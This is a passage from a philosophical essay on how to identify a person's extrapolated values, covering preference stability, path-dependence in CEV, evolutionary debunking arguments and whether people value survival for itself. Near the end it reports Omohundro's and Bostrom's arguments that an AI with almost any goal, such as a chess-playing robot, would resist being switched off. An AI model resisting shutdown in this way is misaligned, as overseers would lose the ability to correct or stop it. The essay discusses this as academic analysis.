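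Another reason the test may be too strict is that people usually have good reason to trust a form they have just filled in. Many who noticed the change assumed they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. Those who didn't notice may have had a real but weak opinion and trusted the form more than that opinion. Noticing the change is therefore better treated as evidence of how firmly someone holds an opinion than as a requirement for having one.

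A choice blindness test can also change the preferences it measures. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes studies in which people who unknowingly received the option they had rejected liked it more immediately afterwards. A machine that tested someone's preferences this way might create some of the preferences it recorded.

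### The same people years later

Panel studies, which survey the same people repeatedly over several years, suggest that broad values such as security, tradition and independence are fairly stable. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, followed New Zealand adults for three years and found that people largely kept their positions relative to one another. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, used twelve years of Dutch panel data and found that values can change during adulthood as well as between generations.

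Researchers often report stability as a correlation between two rounds of questions, which can hide a lot of change. If the correlation for valuing tradition is 0.7 and scores follow a bell curve, about a quarter of the people who started in the top half will be in the bottom half at the second round, although some will have moved only because the questionnaire is imprecise. The correlation also misses any change that everyone shares, so it would be 1 if everyone in the panel came to care less about tradition by the same amount.

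Panel studies also don't show whether people would have kept their values in other lives. A man who has valued obedience for forty years in the same village, among people who agree with him, has hardly tested that value in different circumstances.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Extrapolation has to predict preferences in circumstances that may never arise, and Yudkowsky introduces three terms for what can go wrong, including spread and muddle. Spread is unpredictability, such as a 30 per cent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, depending on things that are random, unknown or too complex to calculate. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would not want a banana if you got one tomorrow, but would complain indignantly that you wanted one if you didn't.

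Distance is how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to you as you are now. The wish to fetch the banana with three ropes and a teddy bear is a short distance away, because the person planning a more elaborate system would readily accept this simpler one. Fred's repudiation of the murder is at a medium distance.

Spread and muddle need different responses. If there is a 30 per cent chance that you will want a banana, a helper can wait until tomorrow and ask. Waiting will not help if you are muddled, because you will be unhappy either way. Distance can be large even when there is no spread. Every galaxy-sized version of Carlsmith might agree about the tiny mirrors, and he would still have no idea why. Testing whether a preference persists therefore mainly detects spread.

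Yudkowsky notes that a person's wish to become better can increase or reduce spread, meaning how unpredictable their extrapolated choices are. If Fred has not decided what sort of person he wants to be, hundreds of later decisions may depend on that choice. But someone who can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were nicer.

### A ranking that survives every frame

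Bernheim and Rangel offer a precise version of the idea that a preference should survive changes of presentation. They describe each choice by a menu of options and an ancillary condition, often called a frame. A frame is a feature of the situation, such as the order of a list or which option is the default, that may affect what the person does but should not affect how we evaluate the result. They rank x above y if, in every admitted menu and frame where both are available, the person is unwilling to choose y.

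Suppose the cafeteria where Joe takes cake or fruit, depending on which is nearer the front, now also sells dry crackers. The table shows his choices for two orders of the food. Each order is listed from the front and leaves out anything not on the menu.

| Menu | Order: cake, crackers, fruit | Order: fruit, crackers, cake |
|---|---|---|
| Cake and fruit | Cake | Fruit |
| Cake and crackers | Cake | Cake |
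| Fruit and crackers | Fruit | Fruit |
| All three | Cake | Fruit |

Joe never takes crackers when he could have cake or fruit, even if the crackers are in front, so both rank above crackers. But he sometimes takes cake over fruit and sometimes fruit over cake, so the relation doesn't rank those two. He isn't necessarily indifferent between them. If he were, a slightly larger slice of cake should lead him to take the cake every time, but he might still take the fruit whenever it was in front.

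The relation never contains a cycle, however inconsistent the person is. Suppose that a gambler chooses a safe bet over a long shot, but would sell the safe bet for $4 and the long shot only for $7. She would presumably take $5 over the safe bet and the long shot over $5, so each option loses to another when she chooses between two. If she is offered all three at once, whichever she takes, the option that beats it in a two-way choice was also available, so the relation no longer ranks that option above it. The same reasoning rules out longer cycles, provided that the person would choose something from every finite menu.

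If Joe would take an option from a menu in some admitted frame, the relation also never ranks anything else on that menu above it. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other relation with this property can rank more pairs of options. The property suits a cautious machine, but it also lets a single odd choice remove a ranking. If Joe once grabs crackers instead of cake in a hurry, and we admit hurry as a frame, cake no longer ranks above crackers. Admitting more frames can only remove rankings.

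Excluding frames has the opposite effect. If we ignore the days when fruit is at the front, cake ranks above fruit. Bernheim and Rangel allow analysts to exclude choices made under confusion or manipulation, but want explicit reasons for doing so. In their example of a hard case, someone picks one option in advance and the other when the moment comes. We could exclude the later choice because temptation influenced it, or the earlier one because people don't fully appreciate a reward until it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel say the choices alone can't settle which one to exclude. If Ana plans in the morning not to smoke and then smokes at the party, the relation ranks neither option above the other until somebody decides which of those times counts.

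### A score for persistence

Requiring a preference to survive every test is strict, so we might instead measure how often it survives. An extrapolation route is one way a person might come to know more and think better, such as reading certain books in a certain order. To illustrate, we give each route an invented weight, add up the weights of the routes on which the preference persists, and divide by the total weight of all the routes.

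Suppose Nadia wants to keep her family's farm instead of selling it. We allow five routes and predict what she would want at the end of each. The weights in the last column reflect how likely she would be to take each route if nobody interfered.

| Route | Still wants to keep the farm? | Weight by likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| A year's thought at home, reading the accounts first | Yes | 0.35 |
| A year's thought at home, reading the accounts last | Yes | 0.35 |
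| A year working in the city | No | 0.05 |
| Long talks with her brother, who left | No | 0.10 |
| Long talks with her sister, who stayed | Yes | 0.15 |

If all the routes have equal weight, her preference persists on three of the five and scores 0.60. If we weight them by likelihood, it scores 0.85. Someone might exclude both sets of talks because her brother and sister have an interest in the outcome. Her preference would then persist on two of the three remaining routes, for an equal-weight score of 0.67. The score also depends on how finely we divide the routes. If we replace the year in the city with four routes, one per city, and she would want to sell after each one, the equal-weight score falls from 0.60 to 0.38.

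None of these changes alters anything about Nadia. As long as the preference persists on at least one route and disappears on another, we can produce any score between 0 and 1 by adjusting the weights. Weighting by likelihood favours her present way of life, because the most likely routes keep her at home. Equal weights avoid that, but give unlikely routes as much influence as likely ones. We could follow Yudkowsky's concern about distance and give less weight to routes that lead to a Nadia whom the present Nadia could not understand, though this would also favour her existing beliefs.

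If she would want her children to be healthy at the end of all five routes, that preference scores 1 however we weight the routes. But the score still depends on which routes we include, since a sufficiently strange route would change even that preference. Whoever chooses the routes will also be tempted to leave out those that lead to values they dislike, much as participants in the true-self experiments tended to attribute the values they approved of to a person's true self.

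The score doesn't detect muddle either. After a year in the city, Nadia might miss the farm if she sold it and resent it if she kept it, so neither "yes" nor "no" would describe the result.

### Stable mistakes and accidental loves

A preference can be stable and still be mistaken, and one that has held in every test so far may change in a test that hasn't been tried. In the first gambling experiment, 70 per cent of the students never put a higher price on the safe bet than on the long shot paired with it. An investigator who asked only for prices, however she worded the request, might conclude that they firmly preferred long shots. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) find that people are quite regular when they choose and also when they set prices, but that the two tasks seem to involve different mental processes. The investigator would see the instability only by comparing the students' choices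 with their prices.

Some errors might be stable across all circumstances. Suppose that people care less about a stranger's pain when the stranger looks unlike them, and that they do so in any mood, under any wording and after any upbringing. This stability wouldn't show that they value such strangers less on reflection. Many would be ashamed of the tendency and glad to lose it, as Harriet would be glad to lose her wish for her co-worker to fail. Implanted attitudes, such as the one that Arbital's pill produces, can also be stable.

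A preference also doesn't have to be stable across every circumstance to belong to a person's extrapolated values. Elena loves her husband Marco, whom she met only because she missed a train. If she had caught it, she would probably have married someone else or nobody, so in nearly all her possible lives she doesn't love Marco. Her love for him is still among the things she values most, so a theory of her extrapolated values that left it out would be wrong.

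If a machine replaced Marco with someone equally suitable, Elena would certainly say she had lost something she valued. This suggests that she values more than a happy marriage, which she would want in most of those lives.

A better reply distinguishes different pasts from different futures. Elena has already met Marco, so an extrapolation that starts from her as she is will include him. We can ask whether she would still love him after learning more about him, thinking about her love in other moods, or hearing arguments in a different order. The question of whether she would have loved him if her past had been different is about how her love began, and the answer gives her no reason to love him less.

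Different pasts do seem to matter for some preferences. If a man despises foreigners because his parents did, and would have admired them if he had grown up next door, that counts against his contempt. The difference may be that his contempt rests on a belief that foreigners are worse people. He would have acquired that belief whether or not it was true, so his holding it is poor evidence that it is true. Elena's love doesn't depend on Marco being more lovable than everyone she might have met. If this is right, imagining a different upbringing is a useful test for preferences that rest on a claim about the world, but a poor one for attachments to particular people and places. Many preferences mix the two. A man's loyalty to his country, for example, may combine affection for his home with a belief that his country is better than others.

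### When the route decides the result

Starting from the person as they are now still leaves many possible futures. Critics of CEV object that its results would be path-dependent, meaning they would depend on the order of the improvements. A person could improve their memory before their judgement, or the other way round. The order in which they learned things, and the feelings they happened to associate with each, might also lead them to different values. If a machine took every possible order into account, its predictions might vary too much to be useful. Railton faced a version of this problem when he had to assume that correcting someone's beliefs in any order would produce the same informed self.

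Yudkowsky accepts that something as small as a bird singing outside a programmer's window could influence humanity's future, but he says that only convergent results should count. CEV should act where "the extrapolation converges rather than diverges", and where the spread is large it should leave options open until people have decided for themselves. If the spread and muddle become too great, his AI leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, or shuts down in a controlled way.

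This answers the objection only where enough of the results converge. Most routes from an ordinary person would presumably preserve the wish to avoid agony, and most of Elena's would perhaps preserve her love for Marco. They might diverge over religion, careers and where to live, which make up much of what distinguishes one life from another. Convergence also depends on the choice of routes, as Nadia's score does. Very little will converge if we include the rewiring that makes people want to eat bricks, while almost everything might if we include only a year's thought at home. The results will also converge on a mistake if every route starts with the same error and none corrects it.

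A person's present preference can be genuine even if different routes of extrapolation lead to different preferences. Nadia wants to keep the farm, and the routes that end with her wanting to sell it don't show that she is confused now. She may have no extrapolated value about the farm beyond what she goes on to decide. If so, a machine should let her decide.

Leaving options open is harder when they expire. Suppose a woman of forty could come to want a child or to be glad she had none, depending on how she spent the next few years. If the machine waits for her values to settle, she may lose the chance to have one. It would do better to tell her that both outcomes are possible and that time is limited, and then act on her decision, even though no extrapolation could show it was the right one.

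## Whether an evolutionary origin counts for or against a preference

Suppose the forty-year-old woman, who could have come to want a child or to be glad she had none, finds that she wants one. Her sister tells her to trust the wish because it is natural, while a colleague tells her to distrust it because it is only biology. Both assume, probably correctly, that natural selection helps explain the wish.

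The sister seems to think that genuine values are rooted in evolved human psychology, while the colleague seems to think that an evolutionary explanation makes a preference suspect. Both could be wrong, and the explanation may only be evidence of how many people share the preference and how hard it would be to lose. People easily confuse these three claims because they all start from the same biology.

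### Why people don't pursue fitness

Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, including copies in relatives. Biologists call success at this inclusive genetic fitness. In *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, Yudkowsky argues that organisms carry out adaptations, traits that spread because they helped earlier organisms reproduce, rather than pursuing fitness. A taste for sugar and fat led people to scarce calories fifty thousand years ago, and now leads them to ice cream. *Adaptation Executors* points out that if taste tracked fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant.

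Yudkowsky explains in *Thou Art Godshatter* why selection did not produce creatures that care only about fitness. Such creatures would need to know what leads to descendants, and biologists have worked that out only recently. Long before any animal could reason about distant consequences, animals learned from rewards that came soon after their behaviour. An apple tastes sweet at once, but it helps the animal reproduce months later, through fat stored for the winter and mating in the spring. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get what they already found rewarding. Replacing all those rewards with a single desire for fitness would have required redesigning the whole system at once, which selection cannot do. People therefore pursue what they find rewarding even when it does not help them reproduce, as when they use contraception or listen to Bach.

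In *Terminal Value*, JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek say that values instrumental to fitness became terminal values for humans. This is a useful summary, but parental love was "instrumental" only in the sense that it helped genes to spread. Fred's desire for box A is instrumental in the more usual sense. He wants the box because he believes it contains the diamond, and will stop wanting it when he learns that it doesn't. A woman who adopts a boy knows that raising him will not spread her genes, and her love for him never depended on believing that it would. Parents don't need any belief about genes to love a child, so correcting such beliefs need not weaken their love.

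Yudkowsky compares an evolved preference to a screwdriver. Its designer intended it to turn screws, but a murderer may buy it as a weapon and a child may use it as a chisel. The designer's intention explains why the screwdriver exists but doesn't determine what people use it for. Likewise, ancestral famines explain why people like chocolate, but each person has to decide how much to value eating it. Yudkowsky likes chocolate, but nobody could have worked out from his ancestry that he wishes it were less harmful and would accept a change either to the chocolate or to his own biochemistry.

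### Music and the abolition of slavery

Yudkowsky's account in these essays could lead a reader to think that a value must have evolved to be genuine, though he does not argue this. If all human motives grew out of evolved rewards, a supposed value without that origin might look like confusion or propaganda.

Music is a good test case because its origin is uncertain. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) discusses the theory that people dance, joke and write poetry because these activities, like a peacock's tail, are hard-to-fake signals of qualities such as health and intelligence. Music might instead be a by-product of traits that selection favoured for other reasons, such as sensitive hearing and the capacity for speech. A violinist's years of practice and her dread of going deaf are equally good evidence that she values music on either theory, and much better evidence than music's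 evolutionary origin. If only adaptations could be genuine values, she could not know whether she really valued music until biologists settled the question.

The wish to abolish slavery is further from anything selection could have favoured directly. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, distinguishes full moral judgements from the unreflective inclinations beneath them, such as the pull to protect a child. She thinks people inherit the inclinations but acquire most differences in their judgements from culture and upbringing. Many societies kept slaves for centuries, and opinion turned against slavery far too quickly for genetic change to explain it.

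Requiring a preference to have evolved roots would exclude almost nothing, because every human preference depends on a brain that evolved. Abolitionism could meet this requirement because it draws on sympathy and on resentment of being dominated. But a slaveholder's wish to keep his slaves also draws on evolved feelings, including his concern for status and for what his children will inherit. Even Beth's devotion to philosophy has evolved roots, though her dean had it implanted overnight. Requiring the value itself to be an adaptation would exclude abolitionism. We could ask which of his feelings the slaveholder would still stand by after understanding his slaves' lives, but his evolutionary history adds nothing to that test of information and endorsement.

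### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Street's argument is a careful version of the colleague's suspicion, but Street uses it against realism, a theory about values, rather than against the values themselves. According to realism, at least some things are good or bad regardless of what anyone wants or approves of, or would want or approve of on reflection. A realist might think, for example, that cruelty would still be wrong even if everyone approved of it, however much thought they had given it.

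Street's first premise is that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. Creatures that sought out danger or attacked their own offspring would have left few descendants. Across cultures, people tend to think that they have a reason to survive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours, and almost nobody thinks the opposite. Chimpanzees also seem inclined to help those who have groomed them or shared food with them. Selection did this indirectly, by shaping inclinations that then affected people's judgements. If humans had evolved more like lions, men would often feel called upon to kill infants that were not their own, women would not hold it against them, and moral opinion would presumably be different too. Street accepts that such evolutionary claims are speculative and says her argument depends on their being roughly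 right.

Street's next premise is that realists must either deny or assert a relation between these selective pressures and the independent truths about value. If they deny it, trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. Our judgements about value might be true by luck, but most are probably wrong. A realist can object that people also steer, by reflecting on their values and revising them. Street replies that we can test a value only against our other values and the facts, and that those other values have the same suspect history.

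If realists assert a relation, the natural proposal is that ancestors who could recognise truths about value had more descendants. Street calls this the tracking account. She argues that it is a scientific hypothesis and that another hypothesis, the adaptive link account, is better. On the adaptive link account, the judgement that one should return favours spread because it got people to return them, much as a reflex gets a hand off a hot surface, and returning favours was advantageous whether or not the judgement was true. This explanation doesn't require independent truths about value, and Street thinks it is also clearer and explains more. Since she finds both of the realist's options unacceptable, she rejects realism.

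Realists have defended both options in the dilemma. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to a tracking account are flawed. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that one option is tenable if a certain normative claim is true, and the other if it is false, so the dilemma gives realists no new reason to doubt what they know about value. Enoch suggests that if survival is at least somewhat good, selection has pushed people towards a true belief about it without their having to detect the truth. But this assumes that survival is good, which is the kind of judgement whose reliability is in doubt.

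The dilemma doesn't apply to theories that make a person's reasons depend on their own attitudes. Street's example is a theory on which a woman has a reason to do something if she would judge that she does in reflective equilibrium, the state in which her judgements fit with one another and with the facts. A person's extrapolated values depend on their attitudes in a similar way, so there is no independent standard that selection could have led them away from. Even a realist can agree, because what someone would want if better informed is a fact about their psychology. The dilemma does threaten a realist who uses extrapolation to discover what is good regardless of anyone's attitudes, because a well-informed and consistent person might still be wrong about that if selection had given them the wrong starting values.

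Arbital ties the word "right" to the minds people actually have. So even if value depends on attitudes, it does not follow that killing infants would have been right if people had evolved like lions. Those people would want to kill infants, but by our standard they would be wrong to do it. Similarly, a different history might have led human brains to calculate something other than the number of apples on a table, but it would not have changed how many apples there were.

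### Discrediting some values and keeping others

Street's argument covers values in general, but other philosophers have used evolution to discredit particular moral judgements. Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, discusses two ways of saving five people from a runaway trolley. Most people would throw a switch to divert it onto a track where it would kill one person, but most would not push a large stranger off a footbridge to stop it, even though this would also kill one person and save five.

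Joshua Greene suspected that people respond more emotionally to the idea of killing someone with their bare hands. He and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they judged such cases, and found more activity in areas associated with emotion when the harm was personal. The minority who approved of harms like the push took longer to answer than those who disapproved, as we would expect if they had to overcome an emotion. Singer calls these results preliminary. Even if they hold up, the delay doesn't show that the slower answer is better.

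The proposed evolutionary explanation is that people have been able to kill at close range for millions of years but have had switches and trolleys only recently. Selection could therefore have produced an aversion to pushing someone but not to throwing a switch. Singer sees no moral significance in how long a method of killing has existed. In *Should We Trust Our Moral Intuitions?* (2007), he adds that killing people with bombs is no better than killing them with clubs. He concludes that we should rely less on such intuitions.

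In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul*, Greene argues that deontology, the approach to ethics that emphasises moral rules, is largely a rationalisation. He thinks consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, is more likely to involve genuine moral reasoning. In *Moral Tribes*, he makes a similar argument about the belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. He argues that selection gave people a taste for punishment because punishing wrongdoers helped to stabilise cooperation, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the true principles of justice matched that taste.

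Kahane's *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011) sets out the structure these arguments share. The first premise is that evolution explains why we hold some belief about value, and the second is that evolution does not track the truth about value. The conclusion is that the belief is unjustified, though it could still be true. Kahane points out that the second premise makes sense only if there are truths about value independent of our attitudes. So someone who thinks that values come from people's attitudes can accept all of Greene's claims about the brain and still refuse to push the stranger.

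If there are independent truths about value, it is hard to let an evolutionary explanation count against some values without undermining many others. Greene asks whether people can be comfortable ignoring distant children in need if they do so only because their ancestors never encountered anyone far away. Kahane replies that concern for nearby children also has an evolutionary explanation, so the argument could just as well lead us to care about no children at all. The same argument applies to self-interest and to the belief that pain is bad. Utilitarians like Singer, who want to promote everyone's well-being impartially, need some such belief about well-being to say what to promote. It wouldn't help to show that a value arose as a by-product or spread by chance, because those processes are even less likely to track the truth.

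Singer defends impartial concern for everyone by arguing that it could not have evolved and must come from reason. Kahane answers with the example of a man who feels driven to count the blades of grass in his own backyard. Someone might convince him that his backyard isn't special and he should count all the grass in the world. But if counting grass was pointless to begin with, counting more of it is pointless too. Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek later defended impartiality together. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and impartiality*, replies that either their argument defeats our conviction that suffering is bad along with partiality, or they can save that conviction and their argument against partiality fails.

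Kahane allows that these arguments may not undermine all our values, because values vary so much within and between cultures that natural selection is unlikely to explain all of them in any simple way. But he thinks that if the arguments work at all, they will undermine very many of our values, including some of the most basic.

Since extrapolated values depend on a person's attitudes, an evolutionary origin does not by itself make a preference spurious. Evolution also didn't override values the person already had, as the dean's brainwashing of Beth did. But learning about the origin can change what someone wants. Suppose two women would both refuse to push the stranger. One refuses because she thinks she perceives a moral fact, and when she hears Greene's explanation, she decides that she was only feeling an evolved aversion. The other says that she could not bear to kill someone with her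 hands and doesn't care where the feeling came from. A full idealisation would include Greene's explanation, and neither woman is necessarily mistaken in how she responds to it.

### What an evolutionary explanation predicts

Kahane quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought that an evolutionary explanation of an attitude is neutral about whether the attitude is justified, with one exception. If someone argues that an attitude must be justified because everyone has it, the explanation undermines that argument, since everyone would have the attitude whether or not it was justified. Kahane thinks this view is too weak, because if a belief rests only on intuition, there may be nothing else to justify it. His objection is fair for beliefs in independent values, but Parfit's view seems right for preferences, and a neutral explanation can still be informative.

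The evolutionary explanation of the taste for sugar predicts that people almost everywhere will have it, won't need to learn it, and will keep it even where sugar harms them. But it is little evidence of how much they value the taste. Many people would take a pill that made cake less tempting and feel they had lost very little. A preference can therefore be nearly universal without people caring about keeping it.

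Love of one's children is probably widespread and deeply held. Kin selection, the process by which genes spread by helping relatives who carry copies of them, gives us reason to expect that parents will care more about their own children than about strangers, and that arguments will seldom remove this preference. But the best evidence that a mother's love belongs to her extrapolated values is that she would refuse a pill to end it, even if the pill made her life easier. The evolutionary explanation is most useful when we know nothing about the particular person, and it counts for little once we do. It would therefore be a mistake to tell a father who feels nothing for his son that he must love him deep down.

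Hostility to outsiders may have an evolutionary explanation that counts against it for a different reason. Suppose, using invented numbers, that guarding against a stranger reduced our ancestors' fitness by 1 unit but prevented an attack that would have reduced it by 100. Guarding would then have increased fitness on average whenever more than one stranger in a hundred was dangerous. If two in a hundred were, selection would have favoured suspecting every stranger, even though the suspicion would have been wrong 98 times in 100.

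If something like this happened, a man's feeling that the newcomers on his street are dangerous is poor evidence that they are. This objection doesn't depend on realism about value, because whether the newcomers are dangerous is a question of fact. He can look at the crime figures, and his hostility may fade if it rested on fear. If he simply dislikes people who are unlike him, the figures may make no difference, and we have to ask whether he approves of the dislike. The explanation also suggests that the hostility could easily return toward a new group, but he might be ashamed of it even if it persisted.

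A machine that knows little about someone could reasonably use evolutionary predictions as a first guess about what they want. But these predictions cannot replace the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann showed a learner needs. Selection depends on what creatures do, so a creature that always did the opposite of what it wanted would have as many descendants as one that did what it wanted, if the two behaved alike. Evolutionary theory therefore gives the machine no independent way to rule out the explanation that Ana wants to smoke at breakfast but never does.

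### What continued selection might remove

Bostrom argues against trusting whatever values selection produces next, which someone might do if they trust present values because selection produced them. People's present motives do not maximise fitness, since a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate constantly to sperm banks, and few men do. Bostrom expects that if technology and society somehow stopped changing, people would evolve to fit them better, perhaps by coming to want offspring for their own sake or by developing an instinctive aversion to birth control.

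His more alarming scenarios involve human minds that run on computers and can copy themselves almost instantly. In one, competition leads these minds to outsource more and more of their abilities to specialised modules, first arithmetic, then language, and eventually decisions about their own lives. Minds that prefer to do these things themselves lose out because they are less efficient. The result could be an extremely productive society in which nobody is conscious. In the other scenario, the workers stay conscious, but those who spend time on music, jokes or friendship lose out to those who only do repetitive work. Even if music first spread as a way of displaying ability, that use might not preserve it, because an auditor could inspect a mind and certify its abilities with fewer resources.

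Bostrom describes these outcomes to undermine confidence that evolution naturally leads to better things, and he does not predict that they will happen. If evolution were heading toward them, he thinks people could prevent them only by changing which traits succeed, for example by taxing outsourcing. This would require a single decision-making power at the highest level, since any region that refused to take part would outcompete the rest. He also rejects the idea that fitter creatures deserve to inherit the world, because a plague that killed every mammal would not be good just because the germs survived.

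Bostrom's scenarios also show why selection is not a kind of idealisation. Selection changes a population by replacing some of its members, which need not give anyone more knowledge or better judgement. If it produced descendants who no longer cared about music, that would not be because they had discovered that music was worthless.

The economist Robin Hanson asks which of the causes that shaped us we should embrace, and which we should reject as random errors. At one extreme, we could embrace every accident that made us who we are. At the other, we could see ourselves as products of selection whose real aim is to keep winning, and reject anything that does not help our descendants win. Someone who took the second view would not object to joyless workers, as long as they were his descendants.

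A more moderate view is that people overestimate how many of their values are ends in themselves. Much of the pursuit of wealth, prestige and safety makes sense as a way to gain the power to do other things. Even the wish that one's values should last into the distant future may have begun as a subgoal of power or reproductive success. Someone who saw it that way might accept descendants who shared only some of those values, and would be less likely to be disappointed, since a less specific wish is easier to satisfy. But loosening a wish to avoid disappointment doesn't show what the person valued in the first place.

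A value that began as a subgoal can also become an end in itself, as when two people who met through business become friends. One test is whether the original goal alone would satisfy the person. If a woman would be content with powerful descendants who despised everything she loved, she may have wanted to pass on her values only for the sake of power. If she would regard that future as a loss, passing on her values has become something she wants for its own sake.

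## Whether people want to go on living for its own sake

A woman might want to stay alive only for the sake of her children, her work and everything else that needs her, or she might also value living for its own sake. A machine that treats her survival as only a means will count her painless death as no loss once someone else has taken over her responsibilities. If it instead puts her survival before everything else, it may sacrifice things she cares about more to keep her alive.

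### What people may want to preserve

"Self-preservation" can mean at least five things. They usually go together, but the table gives a case that separates each one from the others.

| What the person feels or wants | A case that isolates it |
|---|---|
| A reflex fear of danger | A man who has decided that he no longer wants to live still jumps away from a falling branch |
| A dread of dying | A patient would take a drug to end her dread, though it would not add a day to her life |
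| The wish that her body live | She must choose between dying now and spending twenty years in a coma before dying without waking |
| The wish that her consciousness continue | A brain injury would leave her as contented as a baby, with as little understanding |
| The wish that her projects and relationships go on | The school she founded will stay open and her friends will stay close to one another, whether or not she lives |

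A reflex doesn't depend on any view about the future, and fear can shorten a life, as when someone is too frightened of surgery to have a tumour removed. The dread of dying is different from both. Nagel (1970), in *Death*, says he would not really object to dying if death did not follow it. Other people accept death but fear the pain and helplessness that may come before it.

The coma and the brain injury are Nagel's examples. He thinks almost everyone would be indifferent between the coma and immediate death, which suggests that people do not value the life of their body for itself. He cites no survey to support this, and someone who believes bodily life is sacred might choose the coma. The injured person stays conscious and content, but Nagel expects most of us to think she has suffered a severe misfortune. If so, people don't just want some consciousness to continue in their heads. Their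 consciousness doesn't have to continue without a break, since some people like the idea of being frozen for centuries and then resuming their lives.

Philosophers disagree about whether the person would survive in each of these cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) describes three main views of what we are: human animals, creatures capable of self-awareness, or minds. If we are animals, the woman in the coma survives for twenty years, but on the other two views she may stop existing sooner.

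From here on, "survival" means that a person's conscious life continues with enough of her memory and character for her to recognise it as her own.

### Holding the consequences fixed

In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky gives the example of a man who wants to give his sister penicillin only because he expects it to cure her pneumonia. His wish that she live doesn't depend in the same way on what her living would lead to. This suggests testing whether a value is terminal by holding all further consequences fixed and asking whether the want remains.

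Yudkowsky notes, however, that he would weep and let his sister die if saving her would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. It would be absurd to conclude that he had wanted her to live only because he believed no black hole would follow.

His solution is to assign values to complete outcomes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that his sister's life adds 1 to an outcome's value and the destruction of the Earth subtracts 1,000. Saving her and losing the Earth is then worth −999, while letting her die and keeping the Earth is worth 0, so he lets her die. But if the black hole were going to destroy the Earth anyway, saving her would be worth −999 and letting her die −1,000, so he would save her. Her life adds the same value in both cases, but we can see this only by comparing outcomes that are otherwise alike.

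The test is harder to apply to a person's own survival. How much someone values living may depend on what else is true. A man may want to go on living only if his wife does, even though his living isn't a means to keeping her alive. To discover this, we would have to try the test both with her alive and with her dead. Some consequences also can't be held fixed, because they are part of survival itself. If a woman's future experiences must be the same whether she lives or dies, she will have none either way, and we would only be asking whether she wants to live in a permanent coma. We can therefore hold fixed only what lies outside her conscious life.

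Suppose Ruth, a marine biologist, is mapping a coral reef and raising two sons. She can die painlessly tonight or live for another thirty ordinary years. If she dies, her colleagues will finish the map just as well, her sons will grow up just as happy, and nobody will suffer from her absence. If Ruth then has no preference between dying and living, she wanted to live only as a means to these ends. If she still wants the thirty years, she seems to want something about living that isn't a means to them.

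One objection is that what a person wants may include taking part. Ruth may want to raise her sons herself, as well as wanting them to grow up happy. No substitute can do that for her, so the example doesn't provide for everything she cares about. Her survival is part of raising them herself, not a separate means to it in the way that penicillin is a means to recovery. The same is true of much of what people live for, including friendship, marriage and playing in a quartet.

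To allow for this, we can change the example so that Ruth no longer takes part even if she lives. She would spend the thirty years in a pleasant town on the other side of the world. The reef and her sons would do equally well whether she lived or died, and she would get no news of them. If she would be indifferent to living on those terms, her wish to live depended on taking part in her present life. If she would still choose to live, her present projects can't fully explain her wish. She may be hoping for new friends and new work that she can't yet identify. But wanting a future, whatever it turns out to contain, is close to what people mean by wanting to live for its own sake.

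Ruth's answers would still be only moderately good evidence. Yudkowsky recommends questions of the form "Would you do X if Y?" for finding out where a value comes from, but warns that misleading dilemmas can distort the results. Ruth may be unable to believe that her sons would be fine, so when she says she wants to live, she is still thinking of them. Or she may say she would die willingly only because she thinks it would be selfish to say otherwise.

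If her survival is only a means, a machine acting on her behalf could offer a substitute, such as a better-funded research team. Nothing the machine arranges after her death can replace her survival if it is an ingredient or an end, so distinguishing between those two matters less.

### Why behaviour reveals so little

Ruth wears a seat belt, takes tablets for her blood pressure and leaves the water when she sees a shark. She would do all of this whether she wanted to live for its own sake or only so that she could finish her map.

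Omohundro (2008), a computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that advanced AI systems with almost any goal will tend to protect themselves unless their designers counteract the tendency. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is a robot that values only playing chess. If someone turns it off, it will play no more chess, so it has a reason to resist even without placing any value on its own existence.

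Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that if an agent has a goal that extends into the future, there are many situations in which it could help achieve that goal by continuing to exist. He adds that agents with humanlike motives "often seem to place some final value on their own survival", where a final value is what others call a terminal one. This is only an impression, and it would be hard to check because, by his first argument, people will usually have a reason to stay alive whatever they want.

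The fact that people eat does not show that they value survival for itself. Yudkowsky notes that nobody needs a terminal value for opening car doors to get into a car. Similarly, a person who wanted only to finish a map would still eat, because they would see that starving would prevent them from finishing it.

Unlike the difficulty Armstrong and Mindermann raised, this one arises even if the observer knows that Ruth is perfectly rational. The observer could settle the question by watching her choose between outcomes that differ only in whether she survives, but she almost never faces such a choice in real life.

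The pull people feel towards staying alive does not show that they would value a longer life on reflection, because a reflex fear of danger and a dread of dying would produce it either way. The pull does suggest that they are not simply calculating that they will need to be alive later. Bostrom remarks that filing a tax return serves many human goals, but nobody would say that people have a drive to do it.

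An agent's survival doesn't serve its goal if the agent has already achieved it, if others will achieve it anyway, or if the agent's death would help. The philosopher Gallow used decision theory to examine agents with random desires. He found that they would tend to keep their desires and leave themselves more choices, but he didn't find the same general tendency towards self-preservation. Bostrom's claim may therefore not hold for every possible mind, but it seems right about people, who usually need to stay alive for years to achieve their goals.

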